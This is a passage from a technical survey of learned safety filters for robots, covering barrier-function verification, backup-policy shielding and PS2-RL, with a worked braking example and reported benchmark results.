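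Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes its constraint from a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". No exact solution exists for such a task, so they counted collisions in 50 simulated scenes. In a grasping task, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of scenes, but the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 40%. The robot also collided in 46% of scenes with a second filter that received the exact positions of all objects instead of images, so poor vision doesn't explain the remaining collisions in that task. Vision mattered more in a wiping task, where the robot collided in 72% of scenes when the filter used images and 48% when it used exact positions.

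The filter did respond to the sentence. In a separate grasping test, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%.

Tabbara and colleagues took the margin from the simulator in these experiments. They also tested whether general vision-language models could supply failure labels instead, but the most accurate of eleven models recognised only 56% of the failures. A value function trained on such labels would start from margins that mark many failures as safe, and the recursion would carry these errors back to earlier states.

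### What replaces the grid's cost

A grid needs a hundred times as much memory for each added variable. Adding variables to a network instead increases the number of samples needed to get the boundary right, which nobody can calculate in advance. Feng and colleagues expect their sampling, which covers the whole state space, to scale poorly to tasks with many variables and frequent contact. The largest system in this section is the simulated one with 80 variables, and the largest robot is the four-legged one with 36. To handle systems of this size, researchers gave up the assurance that a fine enough grid offers at every state, and they now estimate from samples how often the learned boundary is wrong.

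## Barrier functions and their machine-checked proofs

Barrier functions depend on an inequality that must hold at every state in a learned safe set. Random tests cannot prove that it does, but researchers have written programs that prove it for a whole region of states at once.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state and meets two conditions. First, every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint. Second, at every such state, some allowed action satisfies

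ḣ ≥ −α·h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive number, the decay rate. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, also allow other increasing functions of h in place of α·h, provided they are zero at h = 0.

For a vehicle moving towards the wall, the margin h = d − v²/10 is a barrier function. The distance d changes at rate −v and the speed v at rate u, so ḣ = −v − (v/5)·u. At d = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, h is 5 m. With α = 1, the condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes −10 − 2u ≥ −5, so u must be at most −2.5 m/s².

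Although this condition involves only the current state and input, meeting it at every moment keeps the vehicle safe for all time. It limits how fast the margin h can shrink to a rate proportional to its current value, so after t seconds h is at least its starting value times e^(−αt). A margin of 5 metres is still at least 1.8 metres after one second and about 0.7 metres after two, and it never reaches zero. If the margin starts at zero, the condition requires full braking (u = −5), which holds the margin there. This shows, without simulating future motion, that the states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set.

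The decay rate α determines how early a filter intervenes. With α = 4, the condition at (15 m, 10 m/s) permits even full acceleration. The safety argument relies on the controller being able to adjust its action continuously. If α = 20 and the controller updates only every 0.1 s, the condition at (10.2 m, 10 m/s) requires braking at only 3 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at this rate has, one step later, 19 cm less than the distance it needs to stop.

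### Proposing a function and proving it valid

A candidate for h can come from physics, guesswork or a neural network. Its origin doesn't matter if someone then proves that it meets both conditions.

The simplest candidate for the wall is the constraint itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v whatever the vehicle does, so at (1.5 m, 10 m/s) h falls at 10 metres per second, while the condition with α = 1 allows at most 1.5. The candidate d − v²/12 fails less obviously. At 10 m/s its boundary lies 8.33 metres from the wall, and h falls there at 1.67 metres per second even under full braking. This counterexample refutes the candidate without a crash. The candidate d − v²/8 passes because h rises at v/4 under full braking. The proof is sound, although the safe set is smaller than necessary.

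A failed proof refutes only the candidate, since another function may still work for the same system. This suggests a loop, known as counterexample-guided synthesis. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, run it as follows:

1. They sample states uniformly and train a network on them. The training error penalises unsafe states with h ≥ 0, safe starting states with h < 0, and states where no action meets the second condition.
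2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a counterexample.
3. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid barrier function.

Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Correcting one state can create a violation elsewhere, and the verifier may run out of time.

### Proving an inequality at infinitely many states

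Sum-of-squares programming relies on the fact that a square is never negative. In the wall example, d − h = (v/√10)², so the distance d is a sum of two non-negative terms wherever h ≥ 0. This proves the first condition for infinitely many states. An optimiser can search for such decompositions. Vertovec and colleagues note that the method generally requires the dynamics, the control inputs and the candidate to be polynomials, and that someone must choose suitable terms for the candidate. A common test system with two state variables reportedly has no barrier function of this kind below degree 6. At degree 6, the squares combine 10 basic terms for two variables and 455 for twelve.

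Satisfiability solvers try to refute the candidate by searching for a state that satisfies a formula describing a violation, such as "h = 0 and every allowed action makes h fall". If no such state exists, the candidate is valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains how reliable two common solvers are. Z3 handles polynomial dynamics, and its answer is conclusive whether it finds a violation or rules one out. dReal also handles sines and exponentials, but it computes with a small numerical tolerance. If it finds no violation, the candidate is proved valid, but if it reports one, the violation may exist only within the tolerance. dReal is likely to report such a violation at the exact boundary in the wall example, because full braking keeps ḣ at exactly zero there and leaves no room for numerical error.

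Mixed-integer programming exploits the structure of ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no variable records which case applies to each neuron. Once these variables are fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to check. A network with 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, combinations, so the solver must rule out most of them without examining them individually. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so researchers often replace them with a second ReLU network.

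A ReLU network h divides the state space into pieces on which it is linear, and safety depends only on the pieces that the boundary h = 0 crosses. Zhang and colleagues check each of these pieces and add a term to the training loss that favours boundaries with fewer of them. Where pieces meet, h has a kink and its time derivative ḣ is undefined, so their method also checks the combinations of adjoining pieces. Ten pieces that meet at one point have 1,023 combinations, but Ren and colleagues prove that checking the individual pieces is enough, at least for systems in which a fixed policy chooses every action.

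### Bound propagation with splitting

Vertovec and colleagues prove the conditions for one region of states at a time. They carry bounds on the state through the network layer by layer to get upper and lower limits on h across the region. Their main addition is a way to bound the slopes of h, which ḣ depends on. They combine these with bounds on the dynamics to get limits on ḣ + α·h. If the lower limit is non-negative, the second condition holds throughout the region. If the upper limit is negative and h is non-negative, the region contains a counterexample. Otherwise, they split the region in two and test each half.

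The candidate d − v²/8 shows why splitting helps. Under full braking, ḣ = −v + 1.25v. For speeds from 4 to 10 m/s, a crude verifier that bounds the two terms separately obtains a lower bound of −10 + 5 = −5, although the true minimum is 1. For speeds from 8 to 10 m/s, it obtains −10 + 10 = 0, which is sufficient. Vertovec and colleagues use bounds that are tighter because they vary linearly with the state, but these also become loose over large regions. In their experiments, regions needed the most splitting where h or the condition was close to zero.

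The tests covered six simulated systems, four with two state variables, one with three and one with four, and all six barrier functions passed. On one system, verifying a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. On another the times were 5.8 and 1,820 seconds, and on two more dReal timed out. One of those two used a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which the new method verified in 145 seconds. The hardest case took 2,147 seconds and 3.0 million regions, with no dReal result for comparison. The computer had an old consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so these times are a better guide to the methods' relative speed than to what is now possible.

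### Finding whole regions of counterexamples

Faster proofs help less if each one returns a single counterexample and the next round of training fixes only that state. Many methods therefore search for further violations before calling the verifier, usually by starting from sampled states and following the network's gradient towards a violation. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, point out that this search covers only the area near its starting points. It may find nothing while violations remain elsewhere, and the training loop then starts a slow proof that is bound to fail.

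Their method looks for whole regions of violations. It labels random states according to whether the current network violates a condition there, and fits many randomised decision trees to the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes. The method collects boxes that contain violations until they cover a chosen share of the violating volume with high confidence. It then draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains the network on the true violations. It calls the mixed-integer solver only after it has found no new violations for a while, and only the solver decides whether the network is valid.

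Clement and colleagues' certificate is a discrete-time safety value function, V, for a fixed backup policy. The solver must prove that every state with V ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint and that the backup policy leads from it to another state with V ≥ 0. They measured the certified region as a share of the states from which the backup policy stays safe for 100 steps, using 100,000 random states per system. The table compares their method with slope-following search, with results averaged over three runs.

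| System | State variables | Certified share, slope search | Certified share, region search | Time, slope search | Time, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Model car | 4 | none in 150 min | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

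The certified region is much larger for the arm, but about the same or slightly smaller for the systems with two to four variables where both methods succeeded. Clement and colleagues attribute the result for the cart to its curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly. The time savings are more consistent, but the estimates are rough. For the arm, the standard deviation of the slope search's time was 10,340 seconds, larger than its mean. In a separate comparison, plain random sampling of counterexamples produced no certificate for the arm within 5,000 rounds of training, while the region search needed about 2,100.

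All these shares count only states that the backup policy can handle. The maximal safe set may be much larger.

### When the proved model drives a real car

Clement and colleagues used the car's certificate in a switching filter whose backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor. They prove that the car then stays in the certified set forever, assuming the ReLU network modelling the dynamics under the backup policy equals the real dynamics at every state in the set.

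No trained network meets this premise exactly. Suppose a network overestimates the vehicle's braking by 1%, at 5.05 m/s² instead of 5. The solver correctly proves that, according to this network, 9.90 metres are enough to stop from 10 m/s. But the real vehicle needs 10 metres, so it hits the wall at about 1 m/s. Clement and colleagues suggest absorbing such errors with a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, which would restore a guarantee if the network's error could be bounded over the whole set.

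The verified model of the one-tenth-scale car makes another simplification. Its four state variables are the car's sideways error, its heading error, and the free space on each side, and it treats the free space as constant even though that space shrinks whenever an obstacle appears. In a realistic simulator with a steering delay of 0.11 s, the nominal controller collided in all five runs, and the backup policy, used alone, collided in four. If the proof's premises hold, the backup policy never collides when it starts in the certified set, so in those four runs either the car was outside the set or the model was wrong.

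The filtered car completed all five runs without a collision, but with so few runs the true collision rate could be as high as 45%. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state left the certified set, which the proof does not cover. The physical car completed one run without obstacles and one with six obstacles on a real track that was new to it.

### Disturbances without a safe bound

The proofs so far assume that the motion is fully predictable. Requiring the condition to hold under the worst disturbance would extend them, but only to disturbances with a useful bound. For systems without such a bound, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2023) uses a neural supermartingale, a network W that measures risk, so lower values are safer.

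W is never negative. For a guarantee of 99%, it must be at most 1 at every allowed starting state and at least 100 at every failure state. Until the system reaches its target, the average of W over the possible next states must be at least a fixed amount below its current value. This is again a condition on single steps, which a verifier can check over a whole region.

The guarantee holds because a quantity that doesn't rise on average rarely grows a hundredfold. Suppose W starts at 1 and, at each step, a gust either doubles it or reduces it to 0, with equal probability. Its average stays at 1. To reach 100, it must double seven times in a row, which has probability 1/128, or about 0.8%. In general, the chance of ever reaching 100 from 1 is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. The constant fall in the average also keeps the system from continuing forever without reaching the target or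 failing, so it reaches its target without failure with probability at least 99%.

This probability covers the random disturbances during a whole run. It holds separately for each allowed starting state, so it is a stronger guarantee than one about states drawn at random. It doesn't cover errors in the model. The designer must know how likely each disturbance is, and if real gusts are stronger than assumed, the 99% guarantee no longer holds.

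### Certifying policies instead of states

Barrier proofs keep the network fixed and vary the state, whereas *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) varies the network's weights. It starts with a policy that is safe on one task and retrains it for another while keeping it safe on the first. The method computes a range for every weight of the policy network, such that any combination of weights within these ranges keeps the policy safe on the first task. After each training step on the new task, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

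The proof needs a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method uses this rule to list every state that has at least one unsafe action. For each listed state, it propagates the weight ranges through the network to bound the policy's action probabilities. If a state has k safe actions with a total probability above k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less. The most probable action, which the deployed policy always takes, is therefore safe.

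In Frozen Lake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice, only 10% of runs on the old task were safe after ordinary retraining on a new task. A method that penalises changes to important weights kept 60% safe, and SafeAdapt kept all of them safe. All three methods solved the new task. On larger grids, up to 8 by 8, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

The proof covers only the finite list of states in the old task and doesn't establish safety in the new one. Anisimov and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so the method doesn't yet apply to continuous control. In the wall example, the list would be infinite, and labels based only on the next step would mark full braking as safe at (1.5 m, 10 m/s), where a collision is already unavoidable. The next state has no safe action, although the method assumes that every listed state has one. A continuous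 version would need labels for long-run safety and bounds over regions of states as well as regions of weights.

### A certificate lost at twelve variables

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a motor command and how long to hold it, so that the controller needs to communicate less often. A safety layer predicts the next state and switches to a linear backup controller if a limit such as the maximum tilt is at risk. The backup updates at the shortest allowed interval. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, and the proof shows that the backup never increases it from one update to the next.

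This check succeeded for a pendulum (two state variables), a cart with a pole (four) and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane (six). It failed for a full quadrotor, which has twelve. The backup held each command for 0.04 s, but on this model it is stable only for intervals below about 0.037 s. At 0.04 s, some deviations grow by 19% with each update, doubling every 0.16 s. The backup would work if it could react continuously, so this is the same kind of failure as with the vehicle and its decay rate of 20.

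Haroon and colleagues kept this interval on purpose, to see how the method performs without its certificate. In their tests, the learned policy held its commands for 0.302 s on average, and the safety layer never had to intervene, even when they changed the quadrotor's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. They describe this as a property of the policy under the tested conditions rather than a guarantee. Because the layer never intervened, the tests don't establish whether the backup could rescue the quadrotor. A policy trained with a penalty instead of the safety layer also had no violations, so the absence of violations is weak evidence for the layer.

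Haroon and colleagues say that a shorter interval or a backup controller designed for 0.04 s could restore the certificate near the hover position, so having twelve variables doesn't make such a proof impossible. Even on the three smaller systems, the proof applies only to a linear approximation of the dynamics, and a falling Lyapunov function doesn't by itself keep the tilt within its limit, because one variable can grow for a while as the others shrink.

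### Costs of the network and of the state

Designers want large networks because a larger network can fit the maximal safe set more closely. In the wall example, a ReLU network can only approximate the set's curved boundary with straight segments. For full braking to keep the vehicle inside the learned set, each segment must be at least as steep as the true curve at the segment's fastest speed. With five equal segments between 0 and 10 m/s, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s must be at least 12 metres from the wall, instead of 10. With 50 segments, the required distance falls to 10.2 metres, but each extra segment needs another neuron and adds a piece for the verifier to check.

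For methods that check pieces, the time added by an extra neuron depends on the number of state variables. A single layer of 32 ReLU neurons can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, but a six-dimensional space into 1.1 million. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the maximum by 4 in the plane and by 72 in six dimensions. The running times reported by Ren and colleagues follow this pattern. With two state variables, going from 32 to 96 neurons multiplied the time by 24. A network with two layers of 12 neurons took 565 times as long on a system with six variables as on one with four. Only the smaller system is linear, so not all of this increase comes from the dimension.

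Bound propagation makes it easier to separate the time per region from the number of regions. The size of the network mainly affects the time per region, which faster hardware and better bounds reduce. The number of regions depends on how narrowly the condition holds and grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid. In tests by Vertovec and colleagues, the network with 512 neurons took about 16 milliseconds per region but needed only 9,142 regions. The hardest case had a network with 128 neurons and took 0.7 milliseconds per region, but it needed 331 times as many regions.

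The largest systems here with a completed proof for a neural certificate have six state variables. The four-legged robot has 36, but researchers tested its value function only by experiment. Even the six-variable proofs left out part of the original problem. Ren and colleagues verified systems with no action left to choose, and the proof for the robot arm applies only to one backup policy and to a network model of the arm's motion.

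## Simulating an escape with a backup policy

A barrier proof covers a whole region of states before the system moves, but a safety filter only has to check, at each control step, the state that the nominal action leads to. It can do this by simulating an escape from that state.

The escape needs a backup policy, a controller designed to bring the system to a state known to be safe. Engineers first prove that a small region inside the constraint set, called the base set, is control-invariant. In the wall example, the base set can be the states in which the vehicle is stopped in front of the wall. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, simulated from that state, reaches the base set within a fixed number of steps without violating a constraint. The filter accepts the nominal action if the next state is recoverable and otherwise applies the backup policy's action.

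From (12 m, 10 m/s), one step of u = 0 leads to (11 m, 10 m/s). Simulated full braking from there takes 20 steps and ends 1 metre from the wall, so the filter accepts the action. After one step of u = 5 from the same starting state, simulated full braking ends 5 centimetres past the wall, so the filter rejects the action and brakes immediately. Neither decision requires the braking-distance formula v²/10.

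### Why one simulation covers the whole future

Suppose the model is exact and the current state is recoverable. If the filter accepts the nominal action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, it takes the first step of the backup path from the current state. The rest of that path reaches the base set in one fewer step without a violation, and the base set's own controller can fill the spare step without leaving the set, so the next state is again recoverable. By induction, a run that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states and never violates a constraint.

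*Certify, Then Select* (2026) makes the same argument for policies that commit to several actions at a time. It adds that the proof does not cover a controller that responds to a failed check with an unchecked correction instead of the backup.

Only the base set and its controller need a proof. The backup policy needs none, even if it is poor, because the filter relies on it only in states where a simulation has just shown that it works. If the backup brakes at only 3 m/s², the recoverable set shrinks. If it is a badly trained network that accelerates towards the wall, almost every simulation fails and the vehicle hardly moves. Under an exact model, a poor backup policy causes false-unsafe errors but never false-safe ones.

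A short horizon also makes the filter overly cautious but not unsafe. With 15 steps instead of 20, the backup can stop the vehicle only from speeds up to 7.5 m/s, so the filter rejects higher speeds even far from the wall. By contrast, a value function computed over too short a horizon can classify unsafe states as safe.

### What the filter does instead

The rule described so far is model predictive shielding, which Bastani published in 2021. It either passes the nominal action unchanged or replaces it with the backup action. At (12 m, 10 m/s), it replaces a proposed u = 5 with full braking, although u = 4.7 would have been safe.

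A predictive safety filter avoids this by planning an escape instead of simulating a fixed one. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues describe the basic version in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019). At every step, an optimiser looks for a sequence of N actions that satisfies all constraints and ends in a base set, with a first action as close as possible to the nominal one. For the proposal u = 5, it would return about 4.77. The induction still works because dropping the first action of the previous plan and adding one action of the base controller at the end gives a valid plan for the new state. The recoverable set can also be larger, since the optimiser may find escapes that no single backup policy would take.

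A predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts this with a reachability filter, which only looks up a precomputed value. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the optimiser with a fixed number of solver steps and uses reinforcement learning to set their parameters. The resulting filter needs no explicit model and takes much less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. The paper gives a sufficient condition for lasting safety, but leaves uncertain dynamics and real platforms to future work.

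Engineers can also do the planning in advance. From the model, they compute every combination of state and action after which the constraints can still be met, and the filter then only moves each proposal to the nearest action in this set. For the wall, the set has three dimensions (d, v and u), and its boundary for an approaching vehicle is

d − 0.1v − 0.005u = (v + 0.1u)²/10.

Learning with such a filter has worked on a physical laboratory device with one degree of freedom. For a robot arm with twelve state variables and six torques, the set would have 18 dimensions, so storing it on a grid would be infeasible.

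A backup barrier function uses the simulation differently again. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it as the smallest margin along the simulated backup path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the base set. The filter then looks for the action closest to the nominal one that meets a barrier condition at every point of the path. After τ seconds of full braking, the vehicle is d − vτ + 2.5τ² metres from the wall. If it applies u now, that distance changes at the rate −v − uτ, so the condition is

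−v − uτ ≥ −α·(d − vτ + 2.5τ²) for every τ until the vehicle stops.

With α = 4, the tightest condition at (12 m, 10 m/s) lies near the end of the path and requires u to be at most about −1. The filter therefore brakes gently whether the policy outputs 0 or 5, while the shield would leave 0 unchanged and replace 5 with full braking.

The decay rate must be chosen carefully. At (0.4 m, 2 m/s), full braking stops the vehicle exactly at the wall, so the state is just recoverable. But the condition at τ = 0 requires −2 ≥ −1.6, which is false whatever action is taken. In this example, a limit proportional to the square root of the margin would work, but any limit proportional to the margin itself fails close to the wall.

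### Choosing when to switch

A shield can override a policy even when the policy is safe. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane, its backup policy is to move to an empty lane further over, and another car is pulling alongside in the lane between them. The other car will soon block the lane change, so the shield changes lanes before that happens, even though staying in lane would have been safe.

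The gatekeeper method, which Kim and colleagues compare with the others, simulates the nominal policy for longer before switching to the backup. It tries many switching times and keeps the latest one for which the whole path is safe. The car can then stay in its lane if the lane change works again once the other car has passed. Gatekeeper accepts every state that a shield accepts, because the shield's single switching time is among those gatekeeper tries. The two behave almost alike when the search horizon is short or gatekeeper tries few switching times.

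Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The robot's top speed was 1.5 m/s, and its only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. With gatekeeper, the robot hid there during the first pass and then reached the goal, and the nominal controller was in charge 87.5% of the time. With either model predictive shielding or a backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating into the pocket and never reached the goal, and the nominal controller was in charge 55.3% and 28.8% of the time, respectively. In a highway test with an eight-variable car model, the car reached the goal with all three methods, and the nominal controller was in charge 100% of the time with gatekeeper, 67.5% with model predictive shielding and 60.8% with the backup barrier function.

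These are averages over five trials with predictable obstacles, so they are better evidence about unnecessary interventions than about safety. The extra simulations don't have to slow decisions down if they run in parallel. In the corridor, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision when it tried the switching times one after another and 1.3 milliseconds when it tried them in parallel, the same as the shield.

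### Checking sets of paths and simulated opponents

A single simulated path ignores disturbances, so some methods instead compute a forward reachable set, which contains every state the system could pass through. In Shao and colleagues' version, the policy chooses a short planned trajectory instead of a motor command, and every plan ends with a stopping manoeuvre. Before training, a computer bounds how far the robot can stray from each plan. During operation, the filter accepts a plan only if its path, widened by that bound, misses every obstacle. If no new plan passes, the robot carries out the stopping manoeuvre from the previous one. For example, if a vehicle covers 15 metres by coasting for half a second at 10 m/s and then braking, and it may stray by 0.3 metres, the plan needs 15.3 metres of free road. The same induction as before applies, but it now holds for any error within the bound.

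Such bounds are hard to compute for a walking robot. Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter uses adversarial reinforcement learning to train a backup policy and an adversary. At each step, the filter simulates a match between them from the next state and accepts the nominal action if the backup policy wins.

A simulated escape that succeeds against a learned adversary proves safety only against that adversary. Suppose the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², but the adversary has only learned to reduce this to 4.5. The simulated vehicle stops from 10 m/s within 11.1 metres, so the filter accepts 11.1 metres of free road, although the true worst case needs 12.5. The advantage of adversarial training is that it can handle systems with many state variables. This kind of training also produced the filters for the four-legged robot, which has 36.

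### Learning the backup policy

Hand-designed backup policies tend to be conservative because engineers prefer controllers that are easy to analyse. Since the backup policy needs no proof, it can be a neural network trained to escape from as many states as possible.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) adds such a network to hand-designed backup policies. A state counts as recoverable if at least one policy, learned or hand-designed, works from there. The network may be useless at first, but the hand-designed policies already protect the system, so learning starts within their recoverable set and extends it. Given an exact model, no violation occurs even during training. The paper tests the method only on an inverted pendulum.

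*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which separates learning to escape from learning the task. In the first phase, the backup policy is trained in simulation. A run that reaches the base set safely in N steps receives a reward of βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, and any other run receives zero, so the policy learns to arrive safely and preferably soon. Discounting is harmless here, unlike with learned value functions, because the filter judges a state by simulating the finished policy rather than by using this score.

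The base set comes from classical control theory. Near an equilibrium such as hovering, a linear feedback controller holds the system inside a small ellipsoid, and proving that it does so is manageable even with ten variables.

In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and a second network learns the task. A projection layer replaces each action the network proposes with the closest one that meets the backup barrier conditions. Training runs through this layer, so the network learns from the actions the system executes. The section on safety layers examines how this affects learning. Yun and colleagues prove that the combined policy is safe for any task network, even an untrained one, if the model is exact and every run starts in the recoverable set. They rely on an earlier theorem to claim that the backup action always meets the layer's conditions, but the vehicle at 0.4 metres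 shows that this depends on how the decay limit is chosen.

The trained policy can be the best only among the policies this backup certifies, so a larger recoverable set can allow better performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends training with the most permissive safety filter available.

### PS2-RL against seven alternatives

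Yun and colleagues simulated two tasks in which the target path was designed to leave the safe region. A vehicle described by three variables (sideways position, speed and heading) had to follow a wave with an amplitude of 2.5 metres, but the lane allowed only 1.8 metres to each side. A quadrotor described by ten variables had to fly a vertical loop reaching 3.5 metres under a ceiling at 3 metres.

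Five of the seven alternatives either build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, or are established methods of constrained learning. One SAC learner receives a penalty of 1 for each violation, and another receives 1,000. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO enforce a limit on average cost, and CBF-RL filters actions with a barrier function during training and use. The other two alternatives are a model predictive shield with a learned backup and PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup. Each method produced ten policies, each trained from a different random seed and tested on 1,000 runs. The errors in the table are the distance from the reference path and the deviation from its speed or velocity.

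| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Sideways error | Speed error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 2.14 m/s | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 1.88 m/s |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 1.85 m/s | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 2.24 m/s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 1.22 m/s | 58.6% | 1.94 m | 4.30 m/s |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 4.44 m/s | 70.0% | 10.62 m | 11.55 m/s |
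| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 3.71 m/s | 100% | 3.71 m | 5.27 m/s |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 0.48 m/s | 100% | 1.99 m | 4.07 m/s |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 0.43 m/s | 100% | 1.34 m | 1.69 m/s |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 0.80 m/s | 100% | 0.59 m | 0.78 m/s |

No safe policy can reach a sideways error of zero. A vehicle that followed the wave exactly within the lane, and stayed at the lane limit wherever the wave went past it, would have an error of about 0.35 metres, so 0.53 is fairly close. PS2-RL with the learned backup also had the smallest heading error of all the methods, 0.11 radians. It kept to the target speed less well than the shield did, which fits a reward that weights sideways error about 19 times as heavily as speed error.

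The learned backup policy recovered from more states than the hand-designed one. Within one second, it recovered from 33% of the states on a dense grid, compared with 23% for the hand-designed policy. For the quadrotor, it recovered from 84% of sampled states near the loop instead of 60%, and from 69% of those just below the ceiling instead of 36%. In a separate test with a three-second horizon, the vehicle's recoverable set covered 98% of the maximal safe set, computed on a grid, in a cross-section at 5 m/s. A backup path can thus certify nearly all safe states, at least with three variables.

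Some of the other rows need qualification. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian often broke the constraint despite a cost limit of zero, as in earlier experiments. CBF-RL's barrier function for the quadrotor can influence only the thrust and not the rotation, which severely limits it in a manoeuvre that is mostly rotation. Yun and colleagues also clipped its corrected actions to the motor limits, so the 100% it achieved in the experiments isn't guaranteed.

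The shield's failures seem odd because, by the induction argument, they shouldn't happen under an exact model. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between the two policies at the edge of the lane caused them. The starting states may also be a cause. They were chosen so that the PS2-RL backup could recover from them, but the shield used a different backup policy, so some runs may have begun outside that policy's recoverable set.

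PS2-RL's perfect scores confirm that its software behaves as the theorem guarantees. They are weak evidence of how it would behave on a real quadrotor, because the filter's model and the simulator were the same.

### Removing the layer

To find out which part provides the safety, Yun and colleagues took the quadrotor policy that followed the loop best and switched off its projection layer. The quadrotor then crossed the ceiling in every one of 1,000 runs, and its largest overshoot in each run averaged half a metre. The network had learned to send commands that become good ones after the projection, rather than to stay below the ceiling on its own. Removing the layer to save computation would therefore remove all the safety.

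They also attached the layer to an ordinary policy that had learned the loop without it. This combination was safe in every run, as expected from the theorem, which applies to any task policy. However, the policy trained through the layer had tracking errors 41 to 45% lower.

### What the proofs take for granted

The most fragile premise is that the model is exact. Suppose the filter simulates braking at 5 m/s², but the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s². A policy that never brakes starts 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and coasts to 10 metres before the filter intervenes. The vehicle then hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The induction fails because, after the first weak braking step, the vehicle is no longer on the simulated path.

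Wabersich and colleagues fix this by using a bound on the model error. They surround the planned path with a tube that contains the real system with a chosen probability, and they require the tube to satisfy the constraints. The method also tolerates unbounded random noise. However, each constraint holds only with a stated probability at each step, so a violation can be much more likely over a long run than at any single step. They demonstrated the method on a simulated car. In Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues go further and learn the model itself from data, but they only measure the resulting safety and do not prove it.

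All these filters also treat the measured state as the true state. If a sensor reads 10 m/s when the vehicle is moving at 10.5 m/s, the simulated vehicle needs about a metre less to stop than the real one. Yun and colleagues leave constraints that depend on perception to future work.

Checking the simulated path only at separate moments can miss a violation between them, as when the vehicle entered the wall by 3 millimetres between two recorded positions. Rabiee and Safari add a margin equal to half the checking interval times the state's maximum rate of change times the constraint's Lipschitz constant. They use half the interval because no moment is further than that from a check. For a vehicle moving at up to 10 m/s with checks every 0.1 s, the margin is 56 centimetres. This margin is safe but wasteful, and checking more often reduces it in proportion.

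The run must also begin in a recoverable state. At (1.5 m, 10 m/s), the filter can brake but cannot prevent a crash. Yun and colleagues discarded every candidate start from which their backup policy failed. This is legitimate for testing the theorem, but a robot switched on mid-task may not be able to choose its starting state.

Finally, the base set must stay safe as obstacles move. A stopped vehicle is not safe if a truck is rolling towards it. *Certify, Then Select* requires only a backup that brings the robot to rest when the hazard is static. For a moving hazard, it has a separate proof with stricter conditions, including that the robot starts at rest and that the full stopping manoeuvre is checked after every block of actions. In the corridor test, the obstacle could never enter the pocket, so the pocket was a valid base set.

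The trials with the four-legged robot relax the first of these premises, because the simulation could not contain the exact pull of a human hand, but they lack the proof. The filter for the laboratory device with one degree of freedom was also tested on real hardware, but a filter for such a small system can cover every state in advance. PS2-RL, the gatekeeper comparison and the learned pendulum backup have so far run only in simulation.

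### How the work grows

The filter never has to describe the recoverable set as a whole, so its running time avoids the exponential growth of a grid. For PS2-RL, the projection layer has to satisfy

(N + 1)·n_S + n_B + 2m

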